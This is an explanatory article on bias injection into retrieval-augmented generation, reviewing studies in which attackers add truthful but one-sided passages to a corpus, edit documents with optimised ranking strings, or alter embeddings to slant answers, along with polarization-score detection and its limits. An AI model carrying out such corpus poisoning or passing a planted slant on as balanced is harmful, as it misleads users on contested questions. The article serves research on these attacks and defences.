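# Bias injection into retrieval-augmented generation: stealth, strength and statistical detection

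## What is bias injection into a retrieval corpus?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search step fetches from a collection of documents, called the corpus. This lets the model use information newer than its training data, or documents that belong to one organisation. In a bias injection attack, an attacker adds passages to the corpus that are truthful and well written but all favour one side of an open question. The search step fetches some of them, and the model's answer leans toward that side. Wu and Saxena (2025) named the attack in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*. They later revised and retitled the paper, and now call the attack epistemic bias injection.

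Bias injection is a form of corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents in a corpus to change a system's answers. It is mainly a concern where strangers can write to the corpus, such as when an assistant searches the open web or a copy of Wikipedia. Passages added by the attacker are called injected passages, and all others are called benign passages, even if they are strongly biased.

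### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should stricter carbon emission regulations be imposed?" By this time an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, has already processed every passage in the corpus. The list is the passage's embedding. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, a study of the same kind of attack by a separate group, use an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per text. Texts with related content have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the system embeds the question as well and measures how closely each passage lines up with it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

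$$\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)=\frac{E_q(q)^{\top}E_d(d)}{\lVert E_q(q)\rVert_2\,\lVert E_d(d)\rVert_2}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is a passage, and $E_q(q)$ and $E_d(d)$ are their embeddings. The numerator is the dot product of the embeddings, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so the similarity depends only on the angle between them. For example, if each embedding had two numbers instead of a thousand, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage at (4, 0) would score 3.2/4 = 0.8, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

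This number is the passage's relevance score. It depends mostly on the passage's topic, so an argument for carbon limits can score as high as an argument against them. The formula does not ensure that both are retrieved.

The retriever then ranks the passages and keeps the top $k$, the retrieved set. Wu and Saxena use $k = 5$, as do Yang and colleagues. Wu and Saxena keep the set small because many of their passages are whole articles of more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and a larger set would slow the model down, bring in distracting material and perhaps overflow the input limit. If a system has a filter, the filter picks the five passages from a larger pool, which holds twenty in both studies. The language model then receives the question, the retrieved set and standing instructions, and writes its answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey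 of attacks on RAG, write this process as $y = F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D}), P)$, where $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the corpus, $R$ the retriever, $P$ the instructions, $F$ the language model and $y$ the answer. An attacker who poisons the corpus changes only $\mathcal{D}$.

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, an attacker changes the retrieved set by adding three passages in favour of regulation, with relevance 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76.

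| Rank | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | supports (0.81) | injected, supports (0.84) |
| 2 | opposes (0.78) | supports (0.81) |
| 3 | neutral (0.74) | injected, supports (0.80) |
| 4 | supports (0.71) | opposes (0.78) |
| 5 | opposes (0.69) | injected, supports (0.76) |

Without deleting anything, the attacker has pushed three benign passages out of the retrieved set, which had two passages on each side and now has four on one side and one on the other. A large corpus offers little protection, because an injected passage competes only with the passages closest to the question. Wu and Saxena's main test corpus has 4,662 Wikipedia pages for 452 questions, or about ten per question, so ten added passages already match the amount of benign material on a topic.

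Yang and colleagues point out that the more faithfully a model follows its retrieved sources, the more of their slant carries over into the answer. Standard RAG evaluations reward this faithfulness, among other things, so an answer that accurately restates five one-sided passages can score well on them.

### False answers, hidden instructions and one-sided answers

Much of the early work on corpus poisoning tried to make systems give false answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe *PoisonedRAG* as the first attack of its kind on RAG. It tries, for example, to make the system answer "Tim Cook" when asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" They derive two conditions for a malicious text: the retriever must rank it among the top $k$ for the question, and the language model must give the attacker's answer when given the text. With five such texts per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million,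 the attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of the questions in one dataset.

Other attackers hide instructions in a document, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 confirmed cases on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

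Bias injection keeps Zou and colleagues' retrieval condition but replaces the false answer with a slanted one. An open question has no single accepted answer, so the attacker doesn't plant a wrong one. The injected documents also contain no hidden instructions. Yang and colleagues, who call the attack stance poisoning, define it as the injection of factually correct but highly one-sided documents that change the evidence the retriever finds. To check that their documents fit this definition, two people read 252 of the 588 injected documents. After a review of the doubtful cases, they judged that all 252 made verifiable claims, had support in the supplied sources and clearly took the intended side. Wu and Saxena offer weaker evidence that their passages are truthful, since they rely on careful prompting of the language model that wrote them and on an automated fact-checker.

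The distinction matters because a detector built for attacks with one aim can be useless against attacks with another. Rai trained a small language model to spot hidden instructions. It caught 99.4% of the malicious examples in a test set made the same way as its training data, but almost none of the fluent fabrications from *PoisonedRAG*. A fact-checker is better at catching fabrications than hidden instructions. Neither tool would detect bias injection, because each passage would pass on its own and the slant lies in which passages appear together.

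The literature draws these boundaries less clearly. Zou and colleagues count a biased product recommendation among the answers an attacker might want. *Confundo* (2026) presents a single attack method that can be used to produce incorrect answers, a particular bias or opinion, or hallucinated content. Tran and colleagues sort attacks by whether they harm accuracy, privacy or fairness, and use "fairness" to refer to disparities between demographic groups. A truthful but one-sided answer about carbon regulation does not fit well under any of these headings. Tran and colleagues also reserve the term corpus poisoning for misleading evidence and treat hidden instructions as a separate mechanism, which is narrower than the usage here.

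### Where the idea comes from

Several earlier attacks targeted opinions. BadRAG plants passages that are retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger. Yang and colleagues name one variant, in which the passages present selected facts to slant the answer, as the closest earlier attack to bias injection. *FlippedRAG* (2025) focused on controversial topics and showed that an outsider could change the opinion in a system's answers.

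In *Topic-FlipRAG* (USENIX Security 2025), Gong, Chen and colleagues widened the target from one question to a whole topic, reasoning that people who explore an issue ask many related questions. They also argued that fact-checking cannot settle a question like "Should genetic testing be regulated?", an observation that bias injection builds on. Their attack still leaves traces, because it rewrites existing documents and attaches a short string of words optimised to push each document up the ranking.

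Wu and Saxena's paper followed in November 2025 and used neither the rewriting nor the string. Their attacker only adds new passages that read like ordinary texts on the subject. Yang and colleagues' study, from October 2026, tests the same idea with newer language models and a different set of questions, so the evidence that truthful passages can bias answers now comes from more than one group.

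### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, holds only under assumptions about the attacker, which security researchers call the threat model. For bias injection, the threat model specifies what the attacker can write, what they can see of the corpus, what they know about the question and the retriever, and whether they know the detector.

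Most of the papers let the attacker only add documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another false-answer attack, allows one new document per question and no changes to existing ones. Gong and colleagues instead let the attacker modify a limited number of documents, with a cap on how much of each text may change. If the attacker can only add, every benign passage is still in the corpus, and a filter that removed exactly the injected ones would restore the original retrieved set. If the attacker edits a passage, the defender cannot recover the original text unless the operator kept a copy. Wikipedia edits don't always fit this distinction, since a paragraph added to an existing page may enter the index as a new passage. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but these studies generally assume write access and measure its effects. *ToxicRAG*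 leaves open whether any particular deployment grants such access.

An attacker who can add documents may still be unable to read the corpus. Zou and colleagues and Wu and Saxena both assume that the attacker has no access to the benign passages, and Tran and colleagues describe an attacker who can insert documents but not read or delete them as the realistic case. Gong and colleagues assume partial access, in which the attacker can query the system and receives the retrieved documents along with the answer, as a user of a search assistant that shows its sources would. This access is useful for bias injection because the attacker can see what an ordinary passage on the topic looks like.

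Attacks on single questions assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, while Gong and colleagues work with a set of related questions on one topic. The attacker's knowledge of the retriever varies more. A white-box attacker has the retriever's internal parameters, which is plausible when a product uses a publicly available encoder, and a black-box attacker does not. The black-box attacker in *FlippedRAG* sends many queries and uses the results to build a substitute retriever, while *Confundo*'s attacker cannot query the system. Wu and Saxena's attacker does not know the encoder either, and uses a different one to compare passages.

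Few of these papers say much about an attacker who knows the detector. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a filter against false-answer attacks, assumes that the attacker knows some defence may be present but has no access to the filter's encoder or decisions. It also assumes that injected documents make up fewer than half of the retrieved set, which is not true of the three-out-of-five example above. Wu and Saxena chose not to define a formal contest between attacker and detector because the result would depend on the statistic the detector uses, and they expected neither side to have a clear advantage if both knew it. Their attack procedure makes no adjustment for any particular detector. An attacker who does adjust to the detector is called adaptive, and results from tests against only non-adaptive attackers may overstate how well a defence works.

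### Detection and its two errors

A statistical detector computes a score from what it examines and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. A very simple detector for the carbon question could count how many of the five retrieved passages support stricter regulation. How suspicious a count of five is depends on how often it would occur without an attack. Suppose each benign passage on this question is equally likely to support or oppose stricter regulation, independently of the others. Then the probability is 1/32 that all five support it, 5/32 that exactly four do, and 10/32 that exactly three do. The probabilities of every count from zero to five make up the null distribution, which is the distribution of the score when there is no attack.

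If injected passages fill three of the five places, the count is three, four or five, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, depending on the two remaining benign passages. The operator must choose a detection threshold, the count at which the alarm goes off. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases the detector flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags.

| Alarm at a count of | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
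|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 4 or more | 18.8% | 75% |
| 3 or more | 50% | 100% |

Because the two distributions overlap, no threshold makes both errors small, and moving it only trades missed attacks for false alarms. When attacks are rare, this trade-off is worse than it looks from the table. If an attacker has targeted 10 questions out of 1,000, an alarm set at four or more goes off for seven or eight of those 10 and for about 186 of the other 990, so roughly 96% of the alarms are false.

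The same choice applies to real detectors, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate. On Rai's test set, Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's public classifier for hidden instructions, flagged 90% of the malicious examples but also 69% of the benign ones, because it reacted to ordinary instructional text. Rai's own model had a false-positive rate of 2.6% on that set.

The weak point of the carbon example is its null distribution. If four out of five benign passages on a question support regulation, all five retrieved passages will support it about 33% of the time with no attacker involved ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the false alarm rate rises from 3% to about 33%. The right threshold depends on how benign passages lean on the question, which an operator seldom knows. The example also assumed that someone had labelled every passage as supporting or opposing. Real corpora rarely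 have such labels, so Wu and Saxena replace the count with a polarization score, which places each passage on a line between the opposing views.

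## How can the bias of a passage be measured?

The polarization score comes from research on search engines. People read and trust the top results most, so the order of results can sway opinions even when no single page is misleading. Ziems, Held and colleagues set out to measure this effect in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), across thousands of disputes and without paying people to label each document. For each question, they had a language model write articles on both sides, then used those articles to find the direction in embedding space that separates the two views. Wu and Saxena adopted this method and the WIKI-BALANCE dataset that Ziems and colleagues had built.

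WIKI-BALANCE has two parts. The first contains about 32,000 articles written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, four for each side of 3,996 debate questions. The second, Wu and Saxena's main test corpus, contains web pages that Ziems and colleagues took from the top ten Google results for each question. Wu and Saxena describe these as Wikipedia pages, but only the list of controversial topics came from Wikipedia.

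Ziems and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of ranking bias, which compares a list of results with the most one-sided order of the same documents. They designed the measure to exclude any slant in the documents themselves, which is what bias injection changes. Wu and Saxena use the passage scores but not the ranking measure.

### Building the score

First, a language model writes several passages that take opposing views on one question; Wu and Saxena use eight. These are called anchor passages, and they show where the disagreement lies. An encoder then turns them into embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_J$.

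The second step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which a group of points varies most. Writing $\bar e$ for the average of the anchor embeddings, this direction is

$$\mathbf{u}=\arg\max_{\lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert=1}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(\mathbf{v}^{\top}(e_j-\bar e)\bigr)^2 .$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$, which has length 1, is the first principal component, and Wu and Saxena call it the polarization axis. In practice, software computes the covariance matrix of the embeddings and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The last step is to project any passage $d$ onto the axis, which gives its polarization score:

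$$\mathrm{PS}(d)=\mathbf{u}^{\top}E_d(d).$$

Suppose that an encoder produces only two numbers per text, and that it gives four anchors on carbon regulation these embeddings:

| Anchor | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| supports strongly | (0.92, 0.94) | 1.3 |
| supports mildly | (0.88, 0.66) | 1.1 |
| opposes mildly | (0.24, 0.18) | 0.3 |
| opposes strongly | (−0.04, 0.22) | 0.1 |

Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and their covariance matrix is

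$$\begin{pmatrix}0.17 & 0.12\\ 0.12 & 0.10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The anchors' covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.26 and 0.01, and the eigenvector for the larger one is $\mathbf{u}=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The anchors therefore have a variance of 0.26 along this axis, compared with 0.17 along the first coordinate and 0.10 along the second. The first anchor's score is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 1.3. A new passage at (0.7, 0.4) scores 0.8, slightly on the supporting side of the anchors' average of 0.7.

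### From scores to bias shift

To measure an attack, Wu and Saxena compare the system's behaviour with and without the injected passages. The score of a retrieved set is the average score of its $k$ passages. If $S_0$ and $a_0$ are the retrieved set and the answer without the attack, and $S_1$ and $a_1$ are those with it, the two bias shifts are

$$\Delta_{\text{set}}=\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d\in S_1}\mathrm{PS}(d)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d\in S_0}\mathrm{PS}(d)\right|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{answer}}=\bigl|\mathrm{PS}(a_1)-\mathrm{PS}(a_0)\bigr|.$$

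The encoder embeds the answer just as it embeds a passage. Suppose the five passages retrieved before an attack score 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Three injected passages with scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3 then replace the last three, and the average rises to 1.0, so the bias shift of the set is 0.3. If the answer's score rises from 0.75 to 0.95, its bias shift is 0.2.

Neither calculation needs a neutral point. All four anchors in the table have positive scores, so zero is not neutral there. The anchors' average is no better, since it depends on what the language model happened to write, and the two sides of a dispute seldom agree on where its middle lies. Adding the same constant to every score would move any supposed neutral point but leave the bias shift unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. However, bias shift measures the attacker's effect, not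 the bias of the result. An attack that made a lopsided retrieved set balanced could have the same bias shift as one that made a balanced set lopsided.

In the first version of their paper, Wu and Saxena report bias shifts as a percentage of the average size of the unattacked score. The result depends on the zero point again, because a score's size is its distance from zero, and the percentages are large wherever this baseline is small. With five injected passages pushing in the negative direction, answers shifted by 125% on WIKI-BALANCE and by 454% on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, some of which the researchers had reworded as open ones. HotpotQA had the larger percentage but the smaller shift, about 0.059 compared with 0.075, because its baseline was 0.013 and WIKI-BALANCE's was 0.060.

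Taking the absolute value also means that a move away from the attacker's side counts as much as a move toward it. Random variation counts too, because a language model words its answers differently each time, so some shift appears even when the corpus is unchanged. Gong and colleagues corrected for the random part in their experiments. They had a language model grade each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). In one of their systems, the average change in grade was 0.49 under attack and 0.24 without an attack, so they counted only the difference. Wu and Saxena instead generate three answers per question to limit the influence of unusual ones.

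Bias shift is also better suited to experiments, where a researcher can run each question on both the clean and the attacked corpus. The operator of a live system has only one version of the corpus and may not know whether it is clean. Wu and Saxena report that the average score of their anchors is close to the average without an attack, so anchors might serve as a rough reference point.

### Why similar passages have similar scores

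Two passages that are close together in embedding space must also have close polarization scores. For any passages $d$ and $d'$,

$$\bigl|\mathrm{PS}(d)-\mathrm{PS}(d')\bigr|=\bigl|\mathbf{u}^{\top}\bigl(E_d(d)-E_d(d')\bigr)\bigr|\le\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert E_d(d)-E_d(d')\rVert=\lVert E_d(d)-E_d(d')\rVert .$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last step holds because $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1. A passage that closely resembles an extreme one in wording and argument will therefore also score as extreme.

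The limit is fairly loose, however. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between two passages with cosine similarity $c$ is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, so even a similarity of 0.98 allows their scores to differ by up to 0.2, well above the answer shifts of 0.06 to 0.08 just mentioned. Passages with the same score can also be far apart. In the two-number example, a passage at (0.4, 0.8) has the same score as the one at (0.7, 0.4), although the distance between them is 0.5.

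The quality of the bias score depends on the encoder. If an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "carbon limits work" and "carbon limits do not work", no axis can separate them. An encoder that is good at matching topics may be poor at distinguishing opposing positions.

### How well the score matches other judgments

Ziems and colleagues tested 124 encoders on the articles that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, each of which has a known side. The sign of the score matched the article's side 73% of the time with the worst encoder, 86% on average, and 95% with the best, sentence-t5-xl.

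These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. For each question, Ziems and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the better match, and under that rule, tossing a coin for each of eight articles would be right about 64% of the time. They also tested the axis on the same articles they had used to compute it. Ordinary web pages are harder to assign to a side because their scores cluster around zero, whereas the scores of the model-written articles form two separate groups.

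Wu and Saxena ran a finer test, also with sentence-t5-xl. They took 350 passages on 50 questions, had the language model GPT-5.2 rate the stance of each on a seven-point scale, and compared the ratings with the polarization scores. Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

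where $n$ is the number of passages and $\delta_i$ is the difference between passage $i$'s two ranks. The average correlation was 0.91. With seven passages per question, which is the average here, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.96. Two separate swaps lower it to 0.93, and three to 0.89. A value of 0.91 therefore means that the two orders are nearly the same.

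The rank correlation is good evidence that the score can rank passages by degree of bias, not just sort them into two groups. But it cannot show that a gap of 0.2 means the same amount of bias at both ends of the axis, or on two different questions. The labels also came from a language model, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 and the encoder both treated a harsh tone as opposition, the labels and scores would match even though both were wrong.

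Wu and Saxena write that Gong and colleagues checked the scoring method against human annotation, but Gong and colleagues report less direct support for it than this implies. They cite the size of their grader, Qwen2.5-72B, as the reason to trust it. In their study, 54 students used a question-answering system and then rated their own opinions on a seven-point scale. Those who had used a poisoned system leaned further toward the attacker's side than those who had used a clean one. This suggests that the manipulation was strong enough to affect readers' opinions, but the students did not rate passages, so their answers cannot confirm that people would order passages as the polarization score does.

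Ziems and colleagues come closer to testing the score itself on people. Participants gave their opinion on a question before and after seeing search results in either the most or the least biased order according to the scores. The measured bias did not significantly predict the change in opinion among all 225 trials with ordinary web pages ($p=0.25$), but it did among the 99 trials in which the participant clicked on at least one result ($p=0.036$). People who open nothing are plausibly harder to influence, but those who click may differ from those who don't, so the second result is weaker evidence than an ordinary randomised comparison. The experiment also varied the order of a whole list, so it tests the score of any one passage only indirectly.

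### Where the axis can go wrong

PCA's first component is the direction along which the anchors vary most. It is computed without labels for which side each anchor supports, so treating it as a measure of stance is an assumption. Suppose the anchors on carbon regulation include an economic and a medical argument for each side. If the encoder separates economics from medicine more sharply than support from opposition, the first component will track the subtopic, and both sides will have the same average score.

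Ziems and colleagues give a case where style gets in. On the question of how to enforce copyright against BitTorrent piracy, one side speaks for the entertainment industry and the other for BitTorrent users. Articles for the industry contain more legal language, so a neutral encyclopedia article full of legal terms could score as pro-industry. To reduce this effect, Ziems and colleagues generated extra documents that imitate the style and vocabulary of the originals without answering the question. From these they extracted a unit vector $b$ for the unwanted variation and removed it from each embedding $x$ before running PCA:

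$$\tilde{x}=x-\langle x,b\rangle\,b .$$

The audited search systems ranked in roughly the same order of bias after the correction. That is reassuring for averages over hundreds of questions, but less so for a filter such as Wu and Saxena's BiasDef, which judges individual passages on one question, where a single bad axis can do harm. Their formula applies PCA to the anchors without this correction.

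The sign of the axis is also arbitrary, because the anchors vary equally along $\mathbf{u}$ and $-\mathbf{u}$. A positive score may mean support on one question and opposition on the next, unless someone checks the anchors and orients the axis to match. Wu and Saxena use "positive" and "negative" injection only to distinguish the two directions, so their results for positive injection don't describe attacks in favour of regulation or any other cause.

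The attacker and defender may measure bias along different axes. They write or collect different passages, and Wu and Saxena's attacker also uses a different encoder from the retriever. In the first version of the paper, BiasDef computes its axis from the candidate passages for the question, which may include the injected ones. If both parties work in the same embedding space and their axes meet at an angle $\theta$, a shift of size $s$ along the attacker's axis has size $s\cos\theta$ along the defender's, so at 60 degrees the defender measures half the shift. If they use different encoders, the axes lie in different spaces and the angle between them is undefined, so one can only compare how the two axes rank the passages. Wu and Saxena accept that the scores and signs may differ, but expect the injected passages to stand out to one side on either axis. This is plausible as long as both axes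 reflect the same disagreement.

Even a perfect stance axis doesn't capture the reasons an article gives for its position. Two articles that support carbon limits equally can have the same score even though one argues that limits protect public health and the other that they weaken foreign competitors. An attacker who replaced articles of the first kind with articles of the second would change how readers understand the issue, but the bias shift would be zero.

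Bias is also harder to measure in disputes with more than two sides. In a debate on city traffic, for example, the anchors for new roads might lie at (1, 0), those for a congestion charge at (−1, 0), and those for better public transport at (0, 0.8). With equal numbers of each, the first component is the horizontal axis. The public transport anchors then score 0, the same as a passage that weighs roads evenly against charges, so a large number of one-sided articles about public transport could appear balanced.

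Wu and Saxena defend the single axis by arguing that the first component usually captures the strongest two-sided disagreement, and they suggest using further components for other disputes. Ziems and colleagues similarly propose using anchors for several viewpoints and measuring bias separately on each axis; one could then report the largest value. On the traffic question, a second axis would separate public transport from the other two. Someone would again have to check that each further axis tracks a real disagreement and not a difference in style.

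## How far can injected passages move an answer, and do common defences stop them?

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, the revised version of their paper, Wu and Saxena (2025) score every passage and answer to trace an attack through a RAG system. They measure how many injected passages reach the language model, how far those passages move the retrieved set, and how much of that movement appears in the answer. They use the 452 contested questions and 4,662 pages of WIKI-BALANCE, and also test several common defences.

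### The experiment

The attacker knows the question but cannot see the corpus or the retriever's encoder. They can only publish new text where the system will collect it, such as on a blog or a wiki.

For each question, the attacker has a language model write eight articles from different viewpoints and scores them with their own encoder. The article with the most extreme score sets the stance for up to ten more, which lean the same way to a similar degree but vary in evidence, framing and style. The attacker doesn't need to understand the dispute, because the choice depends only on the score. An attacker who wanted to promote a particular view would only need to read the eight articles and pick one.

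Wu and Saxena attack one question at a time, adding one, five or ten passages, all from the same end of the axis. The retrieved set still holds five passages.

### How many injected passages reach the model

The first version of the paper reports these results for the undefended system when the injected passages push in the negative direction. The last column is adversarial recall (the injected share of the retrieved set) multiplied by five.

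| Passages injected | Adversarial recall | Injected passages among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 4.65 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 4.90 |

A single passage can fill only one of the five places, so its adversarial recall cannot exceed 0.20. A value of 0.19 means the retriever returned it for about 95% of the questions. Five passages took nearly all the places, so adding five more could raise recall very little.

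The injected passages are so effective because most of them match the question more closely than any benign passage does. In the revised version, about 90% of the negative passages for WIKI-BALANCE were more relevant than every benign passage. Out of ten such passages, about nine would therefore outrank all the benign ones, more than enough to fill the five available places.

Wu and Saxena expected this, citing earlier studies in which neural retrievers favoured text written by language models. The form of the corpus may also have helped the injected articles, since each one answers the exact question, whereas a long benign page may deal with it only in part. If the system split long pages into short passages, the best paragraph of a benign page might rank higher than the whole page does here.

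The attack also removes evidence from the retrieved set. Without the attack, benign passages labelled as relevant made up 64% of the set, or 3.2 passages out of five. One injected passage reduced that share by 15%, and at worst the loss reached 98%, which left the model with almost nothing from the original corpus.

### How much of the slant reaches the answer

Let $r$ be the adversarial recall, $a$ the average polarization score of the injected passages, and $b$ the average score of the benign ones. If the benign passages that stay in the retrieved set are typical of the original five, the set's average score moves from $b$ to $ra+(1-r)b$, and its bias shift is

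$$\Delta_{\text{set}}=\bigl|ra+(1-r)b-b\bigr|=r\,\lvert a-b\rvert .$$

Injecting five passages instead of one multiplies both $r$ and the shift by 4.9. Injecting ten instead of five increases them by only about 5%. Once the attacker has filled the retrieved set, they can move the answer further only by writing more extreme passages, which increases $\lvert a-b\rvert$.

Five negative passages moved the average answer on WIKI-BALANCE by about 0.075. That is almost four times the average gap between the mean score of the attacker's eight varied articles and that of the retrieved set before the attack, which was at most 0.02.

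The share of the slant that passes from the retrieved set to the answer is $\Delta_{\text{answer}}/\Delta_{\text{set}}$. In the previous section's worked example, the set moved by 0.3 and the answer by 0.2, so the share was two thirds. Wu and Saxena offer two pieces of evidence that the real share is substantial. Without an attack, retrieved sets and answers had similar average scores, so the models mostly preserved the balance of the retrieved passages. Under attack, answers tended to shift most on the questions whose retrieved sets shifted most, with a high rank correlation across the 452 questions. However, the correlation does not determine the size of the share, because it would be perfect even if every answer moved only a tenth as far as its retrieved set.

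Wu and Saxena gave identical retrieved sets to Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and GPT-4.1, and the answers shifted by comparable amounts. When 4.65 of the five passages lean one way on average, a model that relies on its sources has little else to use. To resist the bias, it would have to draw on what it learned in training or flag its sources as one-sided. The comparison gives no sign that size alone protects a model, but all three models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

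### Open questions and nearly closed ones

Wu and Saxena ran the same attack on two other datasets, HotpotQA and Reddit-Dialogues. The factual questions in HotpotQA were reworded. For example, "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" became a question about how the two directors' backgrounds shaped their films. In Reddit-Dialogues, the system reads a Reddit thread and writes the next reply.

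The attack needs injected passages to be both relevant and biased, and both properties were checked for each dataset. A passage counts as relevant if it is closer to the question than every benign passage, and as biased if its score lies on the intended side of the average for benign passages. The first figure in each cell is for negative passages and the second for positive ones.

| Dataset | Relevant and biased | Biased only | Relevant only | Neither |
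|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI-BALANCE | 87.5% / 86.0% | 9.8% / 12.1% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| HotpotQA | 75.8% / 71.8% | 3.6% / 3.7% | 20.2% / 24.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Reddit-Dialogues | 50.2% / 43.9% | 16.0% / 12.4% | 29.4% / 36.9% | 4.3% / 6.8% |

In the HotpotQA row, about 96% of the passages were relevant, more than on WIKI-BALANCE, so the attacker could easily get them retrieved. But between a fifth and a quarter did not lean the intended way, and answers moved by about 0.059, compared with 0.075 on WIKI-BALANCE. Scores on different questions may not be strictly comparable, but the pattern fits Wu and Saxena's explanation that a nearly closed question leaves little room for bias. Truthful articles about a director's nationality will mostly agree, whereas truthful articles about carbon regulation can reach opposite conclusions by selecting different facts about costs, jobs, health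 and climate.

The Reddit-Dialogues results are harder to interpret because its questions leave less room for opposing stances than those in WIKI-BALANCE, and it has about 50 benign passages per question instead of ten. The larger number of benign passages probably explains why only about 80% of the injected passages were relevant, and the narrower questions probably explain why only 56% to 66% were biased.

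Wu and Saxena conclude that topics with a strong factual consensus are less exposed, since an attacker who wants to contradict the consensus soon runs out of accurate material. One of their own examples shows that this protection is incomplete. For the question "Is the HPV vaccine safe for adolescents?", they imagine an injected passage that mentions several parents' reports of persistent fatigue in their children after vaccination. Such a passage could accurately describe what parents reported and still give a misleading impression of the vaccine. Even a settled question can have enough true anecdotes to fill five retrieval places.

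### Attacks that assume more access

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, by Gong and colleagues, the attacker edits an existing document in two stages. First, a language model identifies the points that matter to questions on a topic and adds the missing ones to the document. Then the attacker adds the string of optimised words described earlier. They find it using a publicly available ranking model because they do not know the system's retriever.

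Across four subject areas, the average answer moved by about 0.5 on Gong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 2, a quarter of the range. In the user study mentioned earlier, participants' positions on contested topics shifted by more than 16% after they used a poisoned system. If that is a percentage of the seven-point rating scale's length, the shift was about one point. With only 54 participants, the estimate is imprecise. If there were 27 people in each of two groups and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a one-point difference would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

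The user study is relevant to bias injection because readers respond to the answer itself, however the attacker produced it. But Gong and colleagues measure answers on a different scale from Wu and Saxena, so it is unclear from these results whether an answer with a bias shift of 0.075 is slanted enough to have the same effect on a reader.

Wu and Saxena overstate how much more practical their attack is than *Topic-FlipRAG*. They argue that *Topic-FlipRAG* needs privileged write access to the database and knowledge of the subject, but Gong and colleagues' own example is an attacker who edits Wikipedia pages, which requires no access to the RAG system's database. This attacker does need a suitable document to edit and the query access described earlier.

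The Biased Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) assumes far more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, designed it to make models express stereotypes about groups such as elderly people, not to take sides in an open dispute. Its documents need not be truthful, as the method rewards them for citing invented studies to appear authoritative. The attacker then changes the embeddings of these documents. If $h_d$ is a document's embedding and $h_q$ the question's, the attacker replaces $h_d$ with

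$$h_d'=h_d+\lambda\,\frac{\langle h_d,h_q\rangle}{\lVert h_q\rVert^2}\,h_q ,$$

which turns it toward the question. With $\lambda=1$, a document whose relevance was 0.6 rises to 0.83 without a change to a single word. The attacker also places the documents first in the index, so that they win near-ties, and alters the prompt so that the model treats retrieved text as fact. Biased answers then provide material for further documents.

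Wang and colleagues tested the attack with fill-in-the-blank sentences from StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes. For each sentence, the model chose a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or unrelated completion. The table gives the share of stereotyped choices before and after poisoning.

| Model | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.50 |
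| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.55 |

The effect on age is large for every model, but the effect on race is less certain. All the figures are multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 20 test sentences per condition. If so, a rise from 0.35 to 0.50 would be a difference of three sentences.

These results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do. Someone who publishes web pages cannot change the embeddings, the order of the index or the prompt, and an attacker who controls the prompt could tell the model to be biased. The design also combines several kinds of manipulation, so the rates in the table do not isolate the documents' effect. Wu and Saxena's results are a better guide to bias injection because their attacker can only publish.

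### Fact-checking and prompts for critical thinking

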